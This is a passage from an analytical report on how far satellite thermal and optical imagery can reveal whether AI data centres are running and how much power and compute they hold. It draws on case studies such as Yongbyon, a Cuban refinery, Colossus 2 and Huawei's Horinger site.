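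Most of a data centre's heat goes into the air, which makes the site harder to detect by satellite, but researchers on the ground can measure the warm air easily. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes how David Sailor and two colleagues fitted cars with fast, accurate thermometers and drove them around four data centres in the Phoenix area between June and October 2025. The sites ranged from 36 to 169 MW. Because several cars drove at once, the researchers could compare the air upwind and downwind of a site at the same moment, which controls well for weather and time of day.

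The air downwind was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and at most 2.2 °C warmer. The warming was detectable up to about 500 metres from the edge of a site, a twentieth of the distance reported in the satellite study. The air leaving the cooling units was 8 to 14 °C warmer than its surroundings, so it had mixed with a lot of cooler air by the time it reached the cars.

This warm air would be a poor target for a satellite, because the ground beneath it warms less than the air does, and only over a strip about five Landsat pixels long. But unlike a hot roof, the warm air moves with the wind, so an analyst could check whether the warm side of a site changed with the wind direction. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would take many images because the signal is under 1 °C.

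### A study with control sites

The best satellite evidence comes from a study led by Jiawei Jing and published in the peer-reviewed journal *Environmental Research Letters* in November 2026. It compares 13 years of day and night thermal images of the 12 data centres near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025, with control sites. Harper reports that the ground became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler by day after a data centre opened. The new roofs reflect more sunlight than the fields they replaced. Marinoni and colleagues found warming of about the same size.

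At night, when waste heat should be easiest to detect, the temperature change directly over the buildings was negligible, and the whole cluster, several kilometres across, warmed by less than 0.3 °C. At sites in dry and continental climates, Jing found that night-time warming began during construction, before the servers arrived, and matched that at ordinary commercial developments such as warehouses. Jing also calculated that warming as large as that in the earlier study would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the data centres can release, close to the 7 to 46 times calculated above.

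Jing works for the Makuhari Development Corporation, which may have an interest in the result. The evidence is also weaker than a sample of 12 sites suggests. *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate*, an openly partisan HeadTopics article, reports that the strongest analysis covers a single data centre, the one where construction and operation were clearly separate in time, although this weakens the article's own case. Still, the finding agrees with the physics. If a 30 MW site had 1,500 square metres of dry coolers 15 K warmer than their surroundings, they would raise the average of ten Landsat pixels by only about 0.2 K.

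The Tokyo result adds to the doubts about Friedland's mid-morning Landsat image of QTS Atlanta 1, which he presented on a poster for HAQAST, a NASA programme that applies satellite data to health and air quality. The same building might have looked cool at that hour if it had a reflective roof, however busy its servers were.

The image also looks sharper than it is. *HeatCast* (2026), a dataset of surface temperatures in American cities, documents that users receive Landsat's 100-metre thermal measurements on a 30-metre grid. A building of 200 by 100 metres fills about 22 grid squares but gets only about two independent measurements. Friedland and his co-author plan to follow several data centres over time, which would remove permanent differences between a building and its neighbours. They would still need comparable warehouses to separate the servers' heat from the roof's.

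### Telling a data centre from a warehouse

Warming after construction does not distinguish a data centre from any other large new building. The site may also become cooler, depending on the roof and what was there before. An analyst who searched the archive for places that warmed by 2 °C would find dark-roofed warehouses, car parks and solar farms, and miss data centres with white roofs.

MODIS is particularly unsuitable because its original thermal pixels are about 1 km wide. The dry coolers of a 15 MW site would warm a pixel that size by about 0.01 K. The coolers of a 1,000 MW site could warm it by 0.75 K, but such a site also replaces a large area of fields with buildings, which itself changes the surface temperature. Marinoni and colleagues used data that end in 2024, before most of today's largest AI sites were running.

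Landsat's archive is more promising for large sites, provided that the analyst separates the effect of the building from the effect of its machines. The analyst can do this by comparing night images taken after the roof was finished but before the servers started with night images taken when the site was running. The roof is the same in both, so its effect largely cancels out. A 100 MW site's dry coolers could warm a single pixel by 7.5 K, far more than anything in the Tokyo study. A second rise in temperature, months after construction ended, would show that something inside had begun to give off heat. This would rule out an empty warehouse, but not a factory that had started its machines.

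## When should the picture be taken, and can heat show that a site is running?

A rise in temperature after construction ends would be good evidence that a data centre has started up. To detect it, an analyst needs images from hours when sunlight doesn't mask the heat from the cooling equipment, and enough of them to tell a lasting change from a warm day. Hardly anyone has published such a series for a data centre, so analysts have to calculate which hours are best. The best evidence that heat reveals activity comes from a nuclear site in North Korea.

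### Sunlight and the time of day

On a clear summer day, sunlight can make a roof hotter than the cooling equipment on it. *From physical surfaces to human-centric heat stress* (2026), a study of Singapore, reports daytime Landsat temperatures above 50 °C, with industrial areas among the hottest. At night, surfaces stay much closer to air temperature, according to *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026).

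The table shows how this affects the contrast. It assumes that the Sun delivers 800 watts per square metre at noon in summer and 300 in winter, and that a clear sky removes 100 at all hours. The roofs lose 25 watts per square metre to a light wind for each kelvin they are warmer than the air. For simplicity, the cooling equipment is always 15 K warmer than the air, although sunlight would also warm its casing a little.

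| Time | Black roof compared with air | White roof compared with air | Cooling equipment compared with black roof | Cooling equipment compared with white roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before dawn | −4 K | −4 K | +19 K | +19 K |
| Summer, 10:30 a.m. | +23 K | +5 K | −8 K | +10 K |
| Summer, noon | +25 K | +6 K | −10 K | +9 K |
| Winter, noon | +7 K | 0 K | +8 K | +15 K |

On the black roof, the contrast disappears when sunlight reaches about 530 watts per square metre. If daylight lasts from 5 a.m. to 7 p.m., this happens soon after 8 a.m. and again shortly before 4 p.m., or somewhat later on a heavy roof that warms and cools slowly. Between those times the cooling units look like cold patches. A thermal image taken at either time when the contrast disappears could show no cooling equipment, even at a busy site.

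By day, reflected sunlight also contaminates mid-wave images. A painted surface at 27 °C that reflects 10 per cent of the light from a high Sun appears about 15 K too warm at 3.7 micrometres and about 3 K too warm at 4.5 micrometres. HotSat-2's daytime filter reduces the error, but the remaining 3 K still exceeds the sensor's noise. Bare metal reflects about nine times as much as the painted surface and, like a mirror, may look bright or dark depending on the angle of the Sun.

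The hours before dawn are usually best for thermal images. There is no sunlight to reflect, and roofs, roads and concrete have had the longest time to lose the previous day's heat. In the Tokyo study, the cluster's slight night-time warming came mostly early in the night, and HeadTopics reports that the cause was mainly built surfaces releasing heat from the day.

Few satellites pass just before dawn. Most thermal satellites fly in Sun-synchronous orbits, so they always cross a given place at nearly the same two solar times, one during the day and the other about 12 hours later. The times below are nominal.

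| Satellite | Usual solar time of passage |
|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | About 10:30 a.m.; about 10 p.m., but with few night images |
| Sentinel-3 | About 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. |
| VIIRS | About 1:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. |
| ECOSTRESS | Any hour, changing from pass to pass |
| HotSat-2 | By day and by night, exact hours unconfirmed |
| TRISHNA and LSTM (planned) | About 1 a.m. and 1 p.m. |

Clock time can be a misleading guide to the Sun's position. Landsat passed over New York at 11:34 a.m. on 9 October 2022, according to *End-to-End Landsat Land Surface Temperature Reconstruction with AlphaEarth Embeddings* (2026), and over Detroit at about 12:16 p.m. on 27 July 2024, according to *HeatMat* (2026). Both cities were on summer time, and Detroit lies far west in its time zone, so the solar time was about 10:40 a.m. in both places. That is a poor time to look for cooling units on a dark roof in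 summer, but a reasonable one in winter.

Landsat collects night images of only some places. 38 North, a website that analyses North Korea, had no night images of the Yongbyon nuclear complex for the period it studied, September 2016 to June 2017 (*North Korea's Yongbyon Facility*, 2017). ECOSTRESS sometimes passes before dawn, but an analyst can't rely on it to return at the same hour.

### Wind, rain, snow and cold

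Wind brings every surface closer to air temperature. In a strong wind, a roof might lose 50 watts per square metre for each kelvin it is above air temperature, instead of 25. On a summer day, that would halve the difference between the black roof's temperature and the air's. Wind therefore reduces the background clutter from sun-heated surfaces. It weakens the signal from the cooling equipment less, because fans already blow air across that equipment.

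Wind can also carry heat from one building to another. In the 2017 study, 38 North warned that the prevailing wind at Yongbyon could carry warm air 120 to 150 metres from one reactor to the next. The camera barely detects clear air, but it does detect steam and any surface the warm air has heated. The distance is only one or two Landsat pixels, so an analyst could easily attribute the heat to the wrong reactor, or to the wrong hall of a data centre.

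Rain cools outdoor surfaces as it evaporates, leaving them at similar temperatures for a while. A film of water also emits thermal infrared well, so wet bare metal no longer looks colder than it is. An image taken soon after rain may therefore have less clutter, although the cooling units will also be wet and cooler.

Snow has a similar effect, because it covers different roofing materials with one good emitter. It can also reveal heat that is too weak for a thermal camera. If a hall is at 30 °C and the outside air is at 0 °C, an insulated roof leaks about 7.5 watts per square metre. This warms the roof by only a fraction of a kelvin, but over a day it could melt up to 2 centimetres of fresh snow, and the bare patches would show in an ordinary photograph. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) used melted snow as a sign of activity at North Korea's uranium enrichment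 plant. Any heated building melts snow, though, so a bare roof doesn't show that the building contains servers.

Cold weather may also change how a site sheds its heat. Many chillers can bypass the compressor when the outside air is cold enough to cool the water directly. In the earlier chiller example, turning off the compressor cuts the total heat by about a fifth, even though the servers' workload stays the same. An analyst comparing October with January might mistake this drop for a fall in computing.

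The coils may get warmer or cooler in cold weather. Cold air removes heat easily, so the operator can slow the fans, which keeps the coils warm, or turn off some units, which leaves cold rows beside warm ones. In winter, halls that draw in outside air often mix it with warm exhaust to keep the servers from getting too cold, so less air leaves the building. Comparing images from the same month in different years avoids some of these problems but takes a year.

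### How often the sky is clear

Clouds block thermal infrared entirely. *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026) explains that over a cloudy area, the sensor measures the temperature of the cloud tops. Clouds also cast shadows that cool the ground beside them, so a building in a clear gap may look cooler than usual if a shadow crossed it a few minutes before.

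Landsat 8 and 9 together pass every 8 days, or about 11 times in a quarter of 91 days. If clouds hide the site 60 per cent of the time,

91 ÷ 8 × 0.4 ≈ 4.6

so an analyst can expect four or five usable images a quarter, one every 20 days on average. If each pass were independent of the last, four in a row would be cloudy 13 per cent of the time, leaving more than a month without a usable image. Real clouds often persist for weeks, so long gaps are more common than this. For their study of Yongbyon, 38 North's analysts rejected seven images as too cloudy and had nothing for November.

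A site in a drier climate would have more usable images. In the New York study, eight of the 60 daytime Landsat scenes from 2022 had less than 10 per cent valid coverage. The other 52 were not all clear, and even a scene that is 70 per cent clear can have a cloud over the building being monitored.

HotSat-2's daily revisit would give about 36 clear images a quarter at the same 60 per cent cloud cover. That assumes a customer orders an image every day and accepts the larger pixels of a steeply tilted view. If HotSat-2 needs to tilt as much as its predecessor, limiting the tilt to 30 degrees would cut the number to about 18.

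Software can fill the gaps in cloudy images. The New York study estimates the missing temperatures from a coarse weather model and a description of what covers the ground. This may work well for mapping a hot city, but it cannot show whether a data centre was running on a cloudy day, because the inputs contain no information about that day's cooling units. An analyst who downloads a gap-free temperature map has to check which pixels a satellite measured.

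### Do data centres keep a steady temperature?

Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that thermal imaging could detect working data centres, because these may stay in a narrow temperature range all day as their chips constantly run and are cooled. They rate thermal imaging as highly feasible within less than a year, but give no measurements to support the idea.

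Operators hold the air inside near a set temperature, but a satellite can't measure that through an insulated roof. The roof's own temperature varies through the day. In the first table, a black roof goes from 4 K below the air temperature before dawn to 25 K above it at noon. If the air also warms by 12 K, the roof warms by about 41 K, whatever is happening inside the building.

Whether the cooling equipment stays at a steady temperature depends on how the operator runs it. A chiller's coils are hotter than the outside air by a certain margin, so their temperature rises and falls with the weather. With warm-water cooling, if the operator always wants water back at 40 °C, the fans slow down on a cold night and speed up on a hot afternoon, and the coils stay at roughly 40 to 50 °C. Scher and Thiergart's suggestion might work at such a site, though only for the outdoor coolers and only with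 pixels small enough to separate them from the roof.

Checking whether a site's coolers stay at a steady temperature would take images from several times of day. A satellite in a Sun-synchronous orbit provides them from at most two times. ECOSTRESS passes at varying hours, but each of its 70-metre pixels would average the coolers with everything else in it. Cryptocurrency mines and aluminium smelters also run day and night, so a steady temperature would not be unique to AI.

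### Training, serving users and changes too fast to record

Training a model puts a different load on a site than serving users does. A large training run keeps nearly all the chips busy for weeks or months. Meta reported that its training of Llama 3 stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of faults, but that the chips still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. The heat from such a run should be almost constant when averaged over a day.

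A cluster's power draw can change sharply within seconds because thousands of chips may pause together while they exchange results or save their progress. Meta described swings of tens of megawatts when this happened. No satellite could record these swings, both because satellites pass too rarely and because the water in the cooling system evens out the changes in heat. If a site with 10,000 H100s and 100 tonnes of water in its pipes dropped from full load to idle for 10 seconds, the water would receive 76 million joules less heat than usual, which would lower its temperature by about 0.2 K. The temperature change at the outdoor coils would be even smaller.

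Demand from users follows their waking hours, but the size of the daily swing is uncertain. Detailed records for whole AI sites are scarce, partly because operators treat them as confidential. If half of the 10,000 H100s sat idle at night, for example, the heat load would fall from 9.9 to 6.1 MW. With the fans at constant speed, a contrast of 15 K would shrink to about 9 K, a change that HotSat-2 could probably measure. But if the fans slowed in proportion to the load, each kilogram of air would carry away as much heat as before and the contrast would stay near 15 K.

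A satellite that always passes at 1 a.m. would record the same point in the daily cycle, so its images could not distinguish a cluster that is half idle at night from one that is half idle all day. Comparing day and night passes might help, but sunlight changes the temperature of the surroundings between passes by far more than 6 K. Operators can also fill quiet hours with training or other work that no user is waiting for, which would remove the difference between day and night activity. Landsat provides one clear image every 20 days, so it can detect only changes that last several weeks, such as a building starting up or shutting down.

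### When does a site start up?

In an article for investors, SatVu claims that the changes in heat its images detect are "objective, timestamped proof" that a site has begun to operate, and that these changes are often visible days or weeks before any public announcement.

The only image SatVu offers is of the Rockdale bitcoin mine, which was already running. The company shows no data centre before and after it started, gives no list of start dates for comparison, and cites no case in which its date was earlier than the owner's. It has had little opportunity to collect such evidence, because its first satellite failed within months and its second entered service only in June 2026. The claim is plausible, but so far it is marketing that SatVu has not backed with evidence.

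Heat can also appear before any chips are running. Engineers usually test a new cooling system with load banks, which are large electric heaters that imitate servers. During a full test, the outdoor coolers may be as warm as they will ever be, even though the building contains no accelerators. If a satellite detects heat weeks before a site opens, a load bank test could be the reason.

After the tests, operators normally add the real load gradually (Uptime Institute, 2026), so there may be no single moment when a site goes live. The dry coolers of a 100 MW site could warm a Landsat pixel by 7.5 K at full load, but only by 0.75 K when a tenth of the servers are on. HotSat-2 should do better, because operators often start one row of coolers at a time, and a single warm row would stand out beside the cold ones. A second image a few weeks later could also help distinguish lasting operation from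 a short test by showing whether the rows are still warm.

### Twenty years of watching Yongbyon would not be enough

Analysts have tested thermal satellites against other evidence of activity most thoroughly at Yongbyon, North Korea's nuclear complex. North Korea expelled international inspectors in 2009, so outsiders depend on satellites. The site has an older reactor that produces about 25 MW of heat, a newer one designed for 100 MW, a laboratory that extracts plutonium from used fuel, and a plant that enriches uranium. The reactors' heat loads are similar to those of AI clusters with tens of thousands of chips.

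Thermal imaging had an early success at the plutonium laboratory. The laboratory looked warm in the late spring and early summer of 2015, which 38 North's *Checks and Balances* (2016) attributes to sunlight on dark roofs, and then cooled with the weather. It began to warm again in February 2016, when winter sunlight was an unlikely cause. Comparing March 2016 with March 2015 removed most of the seasonal effect, and the heat matched signs in optical images that workers were processing fuel. It was less clear when the work ended, because the laboratory still looked warm in August, after the optical evidence suggested that processing had probably finished.

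A larger test came from Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* compares seasonally adjusted temperatures from 29 daytime Landsat images, taken from January 2022 to March 2024, with what UN experts and others knew about the reactors. It lists eight months with strong heat while a reactor was operating and seven with only weak heat during operation. It also describes an image from February 2023 with no distinguishable heat. Landsat therefore gave no clear sign of a working reactor in about half of these cases.

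Beyond Parallel puts more weight on the absence of false alarms, since strong heat never appeared when the reactors were known to be off. This is encouraging, but Beyond Parallel describes only three interruptions in detail. If Landsat gave a false alarm half the time, three correct results in a row would still happen one time in eight. The analysts also found other heat sources nearby. In July 2023 a foundry next to the reactor was the hottest thing in the area, and in winter, low water exposed river rocks that warmed in the sun.

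The results were worse at the enrichment plant, which may be the closest match to a data centre. Its centrifuges run on electricity around the clock, and it has no reactor or furnace to create an obvious hot spot. Beyond Parallel reports that thermal images of this plant and of the plutonium laboratory were ambiguous or contradictory for significant periods. In 2017, 38 North found the plant slightly warmer in some months than in others, but could not tell whether the centrifuges or maintenance work was the cause.

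### A reactor starts up

The newer reactor started in late 2023, while HotSat-1 was in orbit, which allows a direct comparison of thermal and optical images. SatVu's *Use case* (2024) describes limited heat on 28 October, haze on 17 November, and clear signs of operation on 23 November and 6 December.

Ordinary satellite photographs had shown the change about six weeks earlier. Lewis and Schmerler, in *North Korea's ELWR Now Appears Operating*, list more than 50 consecutive images, starting on 10 October, that show water pouring from the reactor's cooling system into the river. Two of them are from 28 October, the day SatVu found little heat. The photographs were also far more frequent than the thermal images because several companies were taking them.

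The thermal images did show that the water was warm, but experts disagreed about what this meant. According to DW, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said the warm water indicated a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. 38 North's *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024) was more cautious, because the reactor's dome looked much cooler than the analysts expected. They thought the reactor might be running at low power, or that the operators might be testing the cooling system with water from a temporary oil heater. Heat at a data centre is ambiguous in the same way, because it may come from load banks used for testing.

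More recently, the older reactor's building has looked colder than the river beside it. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* suggests that new cladding is the cause. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) cites hot water and steam as evidence that the reactor was still running.

### The Cuban refinery

SatVu's best-known recent example is weaker than it first appears. The company says HotSat-2 recorded activity at the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Santiago de Cuba on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced the first products from Cuban crude oil. SatVu says this makes thermal data an early signal where little other information is available.

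The news was already public on 25 April, when CiberCuba's *Díaz-Canel celebrates victory* (2026) described the results of the refinery's first experimental run, including enough naphtha, a light solvent, to cover 15 days of oil and gas production at Varadero. The next day, CiberCuba's *Cuba attempts to extract its own oil* (2026) cited a report in the official newspaper Granma listing three products.

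The dates of the refining runs are an even bigger problem. In Radio Caibarién's *Refinar el crudo nacional* (2026), the refinery's management says the first run took place in March. Periódico Girón's *Refinería Hermanos Díaz concluye con éxito segunda prueba con crudo nacional* (2026) puts the second in late May, and TV Santiago's *Logra refinería santiaguera resultados favorables en procesamiento de crudo cubano* (2026) reports that it ended on 31 May. The image was taken between the two runs. Unless the March run lasted much longer than these reports suggest, HotSat-2 did not record the refining that SatVu says it recorded.

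The refinery may still have been warm. Heavy oil has to stay hot to flow, and boilers or furnaces may run between batches. SatVu could be right about the heat and wrong about its cause. Outsiders can't check this without temperatures or an image from a day when the plant was off. In the same release, SatVu says a gas plant in Australia was running at 50 per cent of capacity, but it doesn't explain how it calculated this or compare the figure with the plant's records.

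### From reactors to data centres

In one respect, a data centre could be easier to judge than Yongbyon, where the reactors release most of their heat into a river and little of it reaches the walls and roofs that Landsat measures. A 25 MW data centre with dry coolers releases its heat through outdoor equipment, and by the earlier figures this could warm a single Landsat pixel by about 1.9 K. That might be enough to show that the site is running if it is compared at night with a similar building nearby that has no servers, but by day the differences between roofs would hide it.

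Ordinary photographs would also reveal less than they did at the reactor, where water and steam showed that it had started. A dry cooler looks almost the same whether it is running or not, although cooling towers often produce visible plumes in cold weather. For a site with dry coolers or chillers, heat may be the only sign of activity that a satellite can record, and HotSat-2 may be the only commercial satellite with pixels small enough to show which rows are warm.

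The analysts who studied Yongbyon could compare each image with years of other evidence about the same few buildings. Nobody has assembled a similar record for AI sites, though it would not be difficult. Several large campuses are opening one building at a time, and information from owners, utilities or permits often shows roughly when each building receives power. Researchers could order a year of night images from HotSat-2 before anyone knew these dates, then compare the two. This would show how early and how reliably heat can be used to tell that a building is running.

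## What do ordinary optical images reveal about a site's size?

Most public estimates of the size of AI sites come from ordinary photographs of cooling equipment, without heat measurements. Analysts can usually estimate a site's power capacity from these photographs to within a factor of about 1.4, and they have caught companies overstating their progress this way. The photographs are much weaker evidence of which chips a site holds and how heavily those chips are used.

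Optical images are popular partly because they are easy to get. Google Earth provides some for free, and the Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial ones at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. They are also much sharper than thermal images. About 136 pixels, each 30 centimetres wide, would fit into one HotSat-2 pixel. Analysts can use images from any clear day because a chiller has the same number of fans in every season.

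In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI calls cooling "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption". His group then uses power consumption to estimate computing power and cost. Cooling indicates power use because an owner who wants to run every chip at once has to install enough cooling for all of them.

### From fans to chips

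An analyst first needs a candidate building, and looking for one site sometimes turns up others. Epoch AI's staff found new Amazon and Microsoft sites while searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus. The Federation of American Scientists suggests ruling out a huge building if it has only trucks and loading areas along its edges, because it is probably a warehouse.

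The next step is to identify the type of cooling. Cooling towers stand in rectangular blocks with a few large round fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans in a grid. Backup generators are also long boxes in rows, but they have no fans. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, where an analyst can't count them.

The analyst then counts the units and the fans on each, and measures the width of the fans and the ground each unit covers. To convert these into cooling capacity, Epoch AI fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For air-cooled chillers, the model predicts capacity from the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate model. The power estimates follow from two formulas:

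IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling must also remove. Peak PUE is the ratio of the facility's total power capacity to its IT power capacity, whereas annual PUE compares the energy used over a year. When it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

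The Google building in Omaha shows how this works. For its 14 cooling-tower fans, each 5.5 metres wide, the model gives a total of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document states the towers' capacity as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit implies

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW,

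within 1 per cent of the estimate from the photograph. Both are ratings of the equipment, and neither is a measurement of the heat that leaves it. The IT power must be somewhat lower than the cooling capacity. With an overhead of 1.1, for example, it would be 191 MW, and the facility power 230 MW.

The remaining steps depend on the chip:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

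H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server overhead covers the server's other parts, such as memory and ordinary processors, and the IT overhead is the 14 per cent added for switches and storage. The last number is the H100's peak rate. Where Epoch AI has to guess the chip, it assumes that chips enter service about three months after they are sold. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes the chip is NVIDIA's B200.

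At xAI's Colossus 2, the chips are known. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) records 121 air-cooled chillers in an image from 8 September 2025, enough to support 200 MW. Independently, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reports a count of 119 by 22 August and the same 200 MW. The first cluster there had about 110,000 GB200 chips in servers drawing 210 MW, according to a filing by SpaceX, xAI's parent company. With the IT overhead, that comes to 2.18 kW per chip. An analyst who had only the photograph, but guessed the chip correctly, would therefore have estimated

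200 MW ÷ 2.18 kW ≈ 92,000 chips,

about 16 per cent too few. Each of these chips counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the estimate would have been 232,000 H100-equivalents instead of 278,000. That is a good result for counting boxes, although xAI may have added chillers between the photograph and the start of the full cluster in October.

### How far off can the estimate be?

The same cooling unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on fan speed and on the temperatures of the air and water. Epoch AI infers from product specifications that a unit's true capacity could be as much as double or half its model's estimate. In practice the errors have been smaller. The estimates nearly matched the true cooling capacity in the two cases where the group obtained it. Where the group had another reference, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were between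 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value.

These comparisons make the model look a little more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted it using the same reference data. The group's further analysis is probably a fairer guide. In it, 80 per cent of the IT power estimates fell within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At that accuracy, if sites were estimated at 100 MW, the true figure would be between 71 and 140 MW for about four in five of them.

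Other evidence can narrow the range. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI used six sources, including reported capacities and its own cooling and chip models. They gave facility powers of 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### The gigawatt claim at Colossus 2

A large enough exaggeration is easy to expose despite these errors. On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk announced on X that Colossus 2 was operational, that it was the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", and that it would be upgraded to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site was running but would probably not reach a gigawatt until May. ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's statement that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, "even in winter conditions". The cooling in place was enough for about 350 megawatts.

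At 2.18 kW each, 550,000 chips would need about 1,200 MW, while 350 MW would serve about 160,000. The remark about winter matters because the obvious defence of Musk's claim would otherwise be that cold air lets the same equipment remove more heat. Even if every cooling unit could remove twice as much heat as the model predicts, the site would have fallen short of a gigawatt.

The later record in Epoch AI's entry for the site supports the correction.

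| Date of image | Cooling equipment | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | Air-cooled chillers | 239 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | More chillers; first array of dry coolers almost complete, two more begun | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | First array running, second about half complete | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Enough for about 850 MW | 946 MW |

SpaceX's filing lists 210 MW for the first cluster and 220 MW for the second, counting only the servers. If Epoch AI has matched the clusters to the right images, the site had 430 MW in April by the company's own figures, while Musk had promised 1.5 GW for that month. ITC.ua mentions no reply from xAI, only an answer generated by the company's chatbot, Grok, that also described a staged launch as possible.

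Epoch AI's own forecasts had also been too optimistic. When it launched its database in November 2025, it expected Colossus 2 to pass a gigawatt of facility power in February. If facility power is about 1.3 times IT power, the site had roughly 640 MW in April and 1,230 MW in mid-June, so the revised forecast of May was about right.

The best estimates rely heavily on what companies disclose. The June figure of 946 MW, for example, is the roughly 830 MW of server power in SpaceX's filing multiplied by 1.14. The photographs served as a check. They showed cooling equipment for about 850 MW and gas turbines that could supply about 900 MW of IT power. An estimate from images alone would have been about 10 per cent lower, still well within the usual error.

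### Huawei's site at Horinger

Analysts have less to check the images against for a site in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated in November, estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling equipment on four buildings, three of them in operation, and estimated a capacity of 286 MW. It compared this with its estimates for the electrical substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The three figures are reasonably close, although a substation may be built larger than needed and generators may cover only part of the load.

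Much of the difference between 286 and 170 MW comes from information other than the images. The fourth building had yet to open, and Epoch AI also reduces its figures because only about 76 per cent of the racks in the district are reportedly in use. Once that building opens, it expects 216 MW, which is 76 per cent of 286. If the reported share is wrong, or if Huawei's share differs from the district's, the estimate is wrong by the same proportion, even if the analysts counted the fans correctly.

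Converting megawatts to computing power adds another uncertainty. From Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay before chips enter service, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs. Each H100-equivalent there therefore takes about 2,100 watts, compared with 845 at Colossus 2. An analyst who wrongly assumed that both sites used the same chips would have estimated about 200,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, which is too high by a factor of 2.5. That error is larger than the usual error in estimating the power.

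Horinger is still small by American standards. Xataka reports that it had about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, and by December, after Colossus 2 had grown, the figure was 5.5 per cent. Even with 200,000 H100-equivalents, Horinger would have had less than a seventh of Colossus 2's capacity.

### Construction in Ajman, cooling in Memphis

Photographs are most reliable for following construction, because an analyst can see whether a building has a roof without using a model. The Federation of American Scientists used them to check announcements by Khazna, a data centre company building a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth.

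On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, but it was taken 18 days before the announcement, so it does not quite refute the claim. Later images are stronger evidence against it, because in August the visible metal framework was still only nearing completion and part of the building's eastern end was bare foundation. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The schedule also slipped, from a promise of operation by the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the initial phase.

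The study's second case is the first Colossus site in Memphis, where Epoch AI's cooling method gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW against an expected capacity of 300 MW. The Federation of American Scientists describes the estimate as in line with the published figure, but the range is so wide that a claim of 220 or 480 MW would also have fit. The estimate could have revealed an error on the scale of Musk's gigawatt claim, but not a 50% overstatement of capacity.

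Substations gave a more precise estimate. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one planned substation, and a third substation in the images was about the same size. The study inferred that the third could also supply about 150 MW, which matches the additional power that the utility said xAI had requested.

Later information suggests that the expected 300 MW was about right. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the site had 268 MW of IT power on 19 October 2025, the date of the study's main image. It estimates 340 MW from November, when it assumes the third substation began supplying the building. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use the whole site, which it described as having more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs.

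### The objection from Heim and Pilz

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, the number and type of chips and the power consumption are all difficult to determine from images. The study's response is that optical images cannot show GPUs or other indoor equipment, but are still valuable for checking visible infrastructure and construction, and for broad estimates of capacity.

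This reply defends a different use of the images from the one Heim and Pilz criticised, and their objection still holds for the type of chip. The chip estimate for Horinger relies on sales data, and the one for Colossus 2 relies on a company filing. If the type is unknown, the number of chips is also uncertain, even when the power is known.

Epoch AI's comparisons suggest that photographs usually give a site's power capacity to within a factor of 1.4, which is enough to rank the largest sites and follow their growth. The objection now seems too pessimistic about capacity, but it still seems right about consumption, because photographs cannot show how much of that capacity a site was using when the satellite passed over.

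The study suggests that images of the foundations, taken before the roof goes on, may reveal how the builders plan to arrange the racks, so an analyst could estimate the number of rows. This requires a sharp image from the right few weeks, and it would still not show what the owner later put in the racks.

### Capacity and use

Optical images can show a few signs that cooling equipment is running. A satellite camera may record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan blade leaves coloured smears in the image. Epoch AI judged that the first building at Horinger was operating in June 2025 because its cooling towers showed these smears and its exterior was finished. In March 2026, Epoch AI found condensed water vapour above some of that building's towers. Another building had towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI concluded that it was not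 yet running at full capacity. By May, images of the second building showed cars parked outside and coloured smears at its fans.

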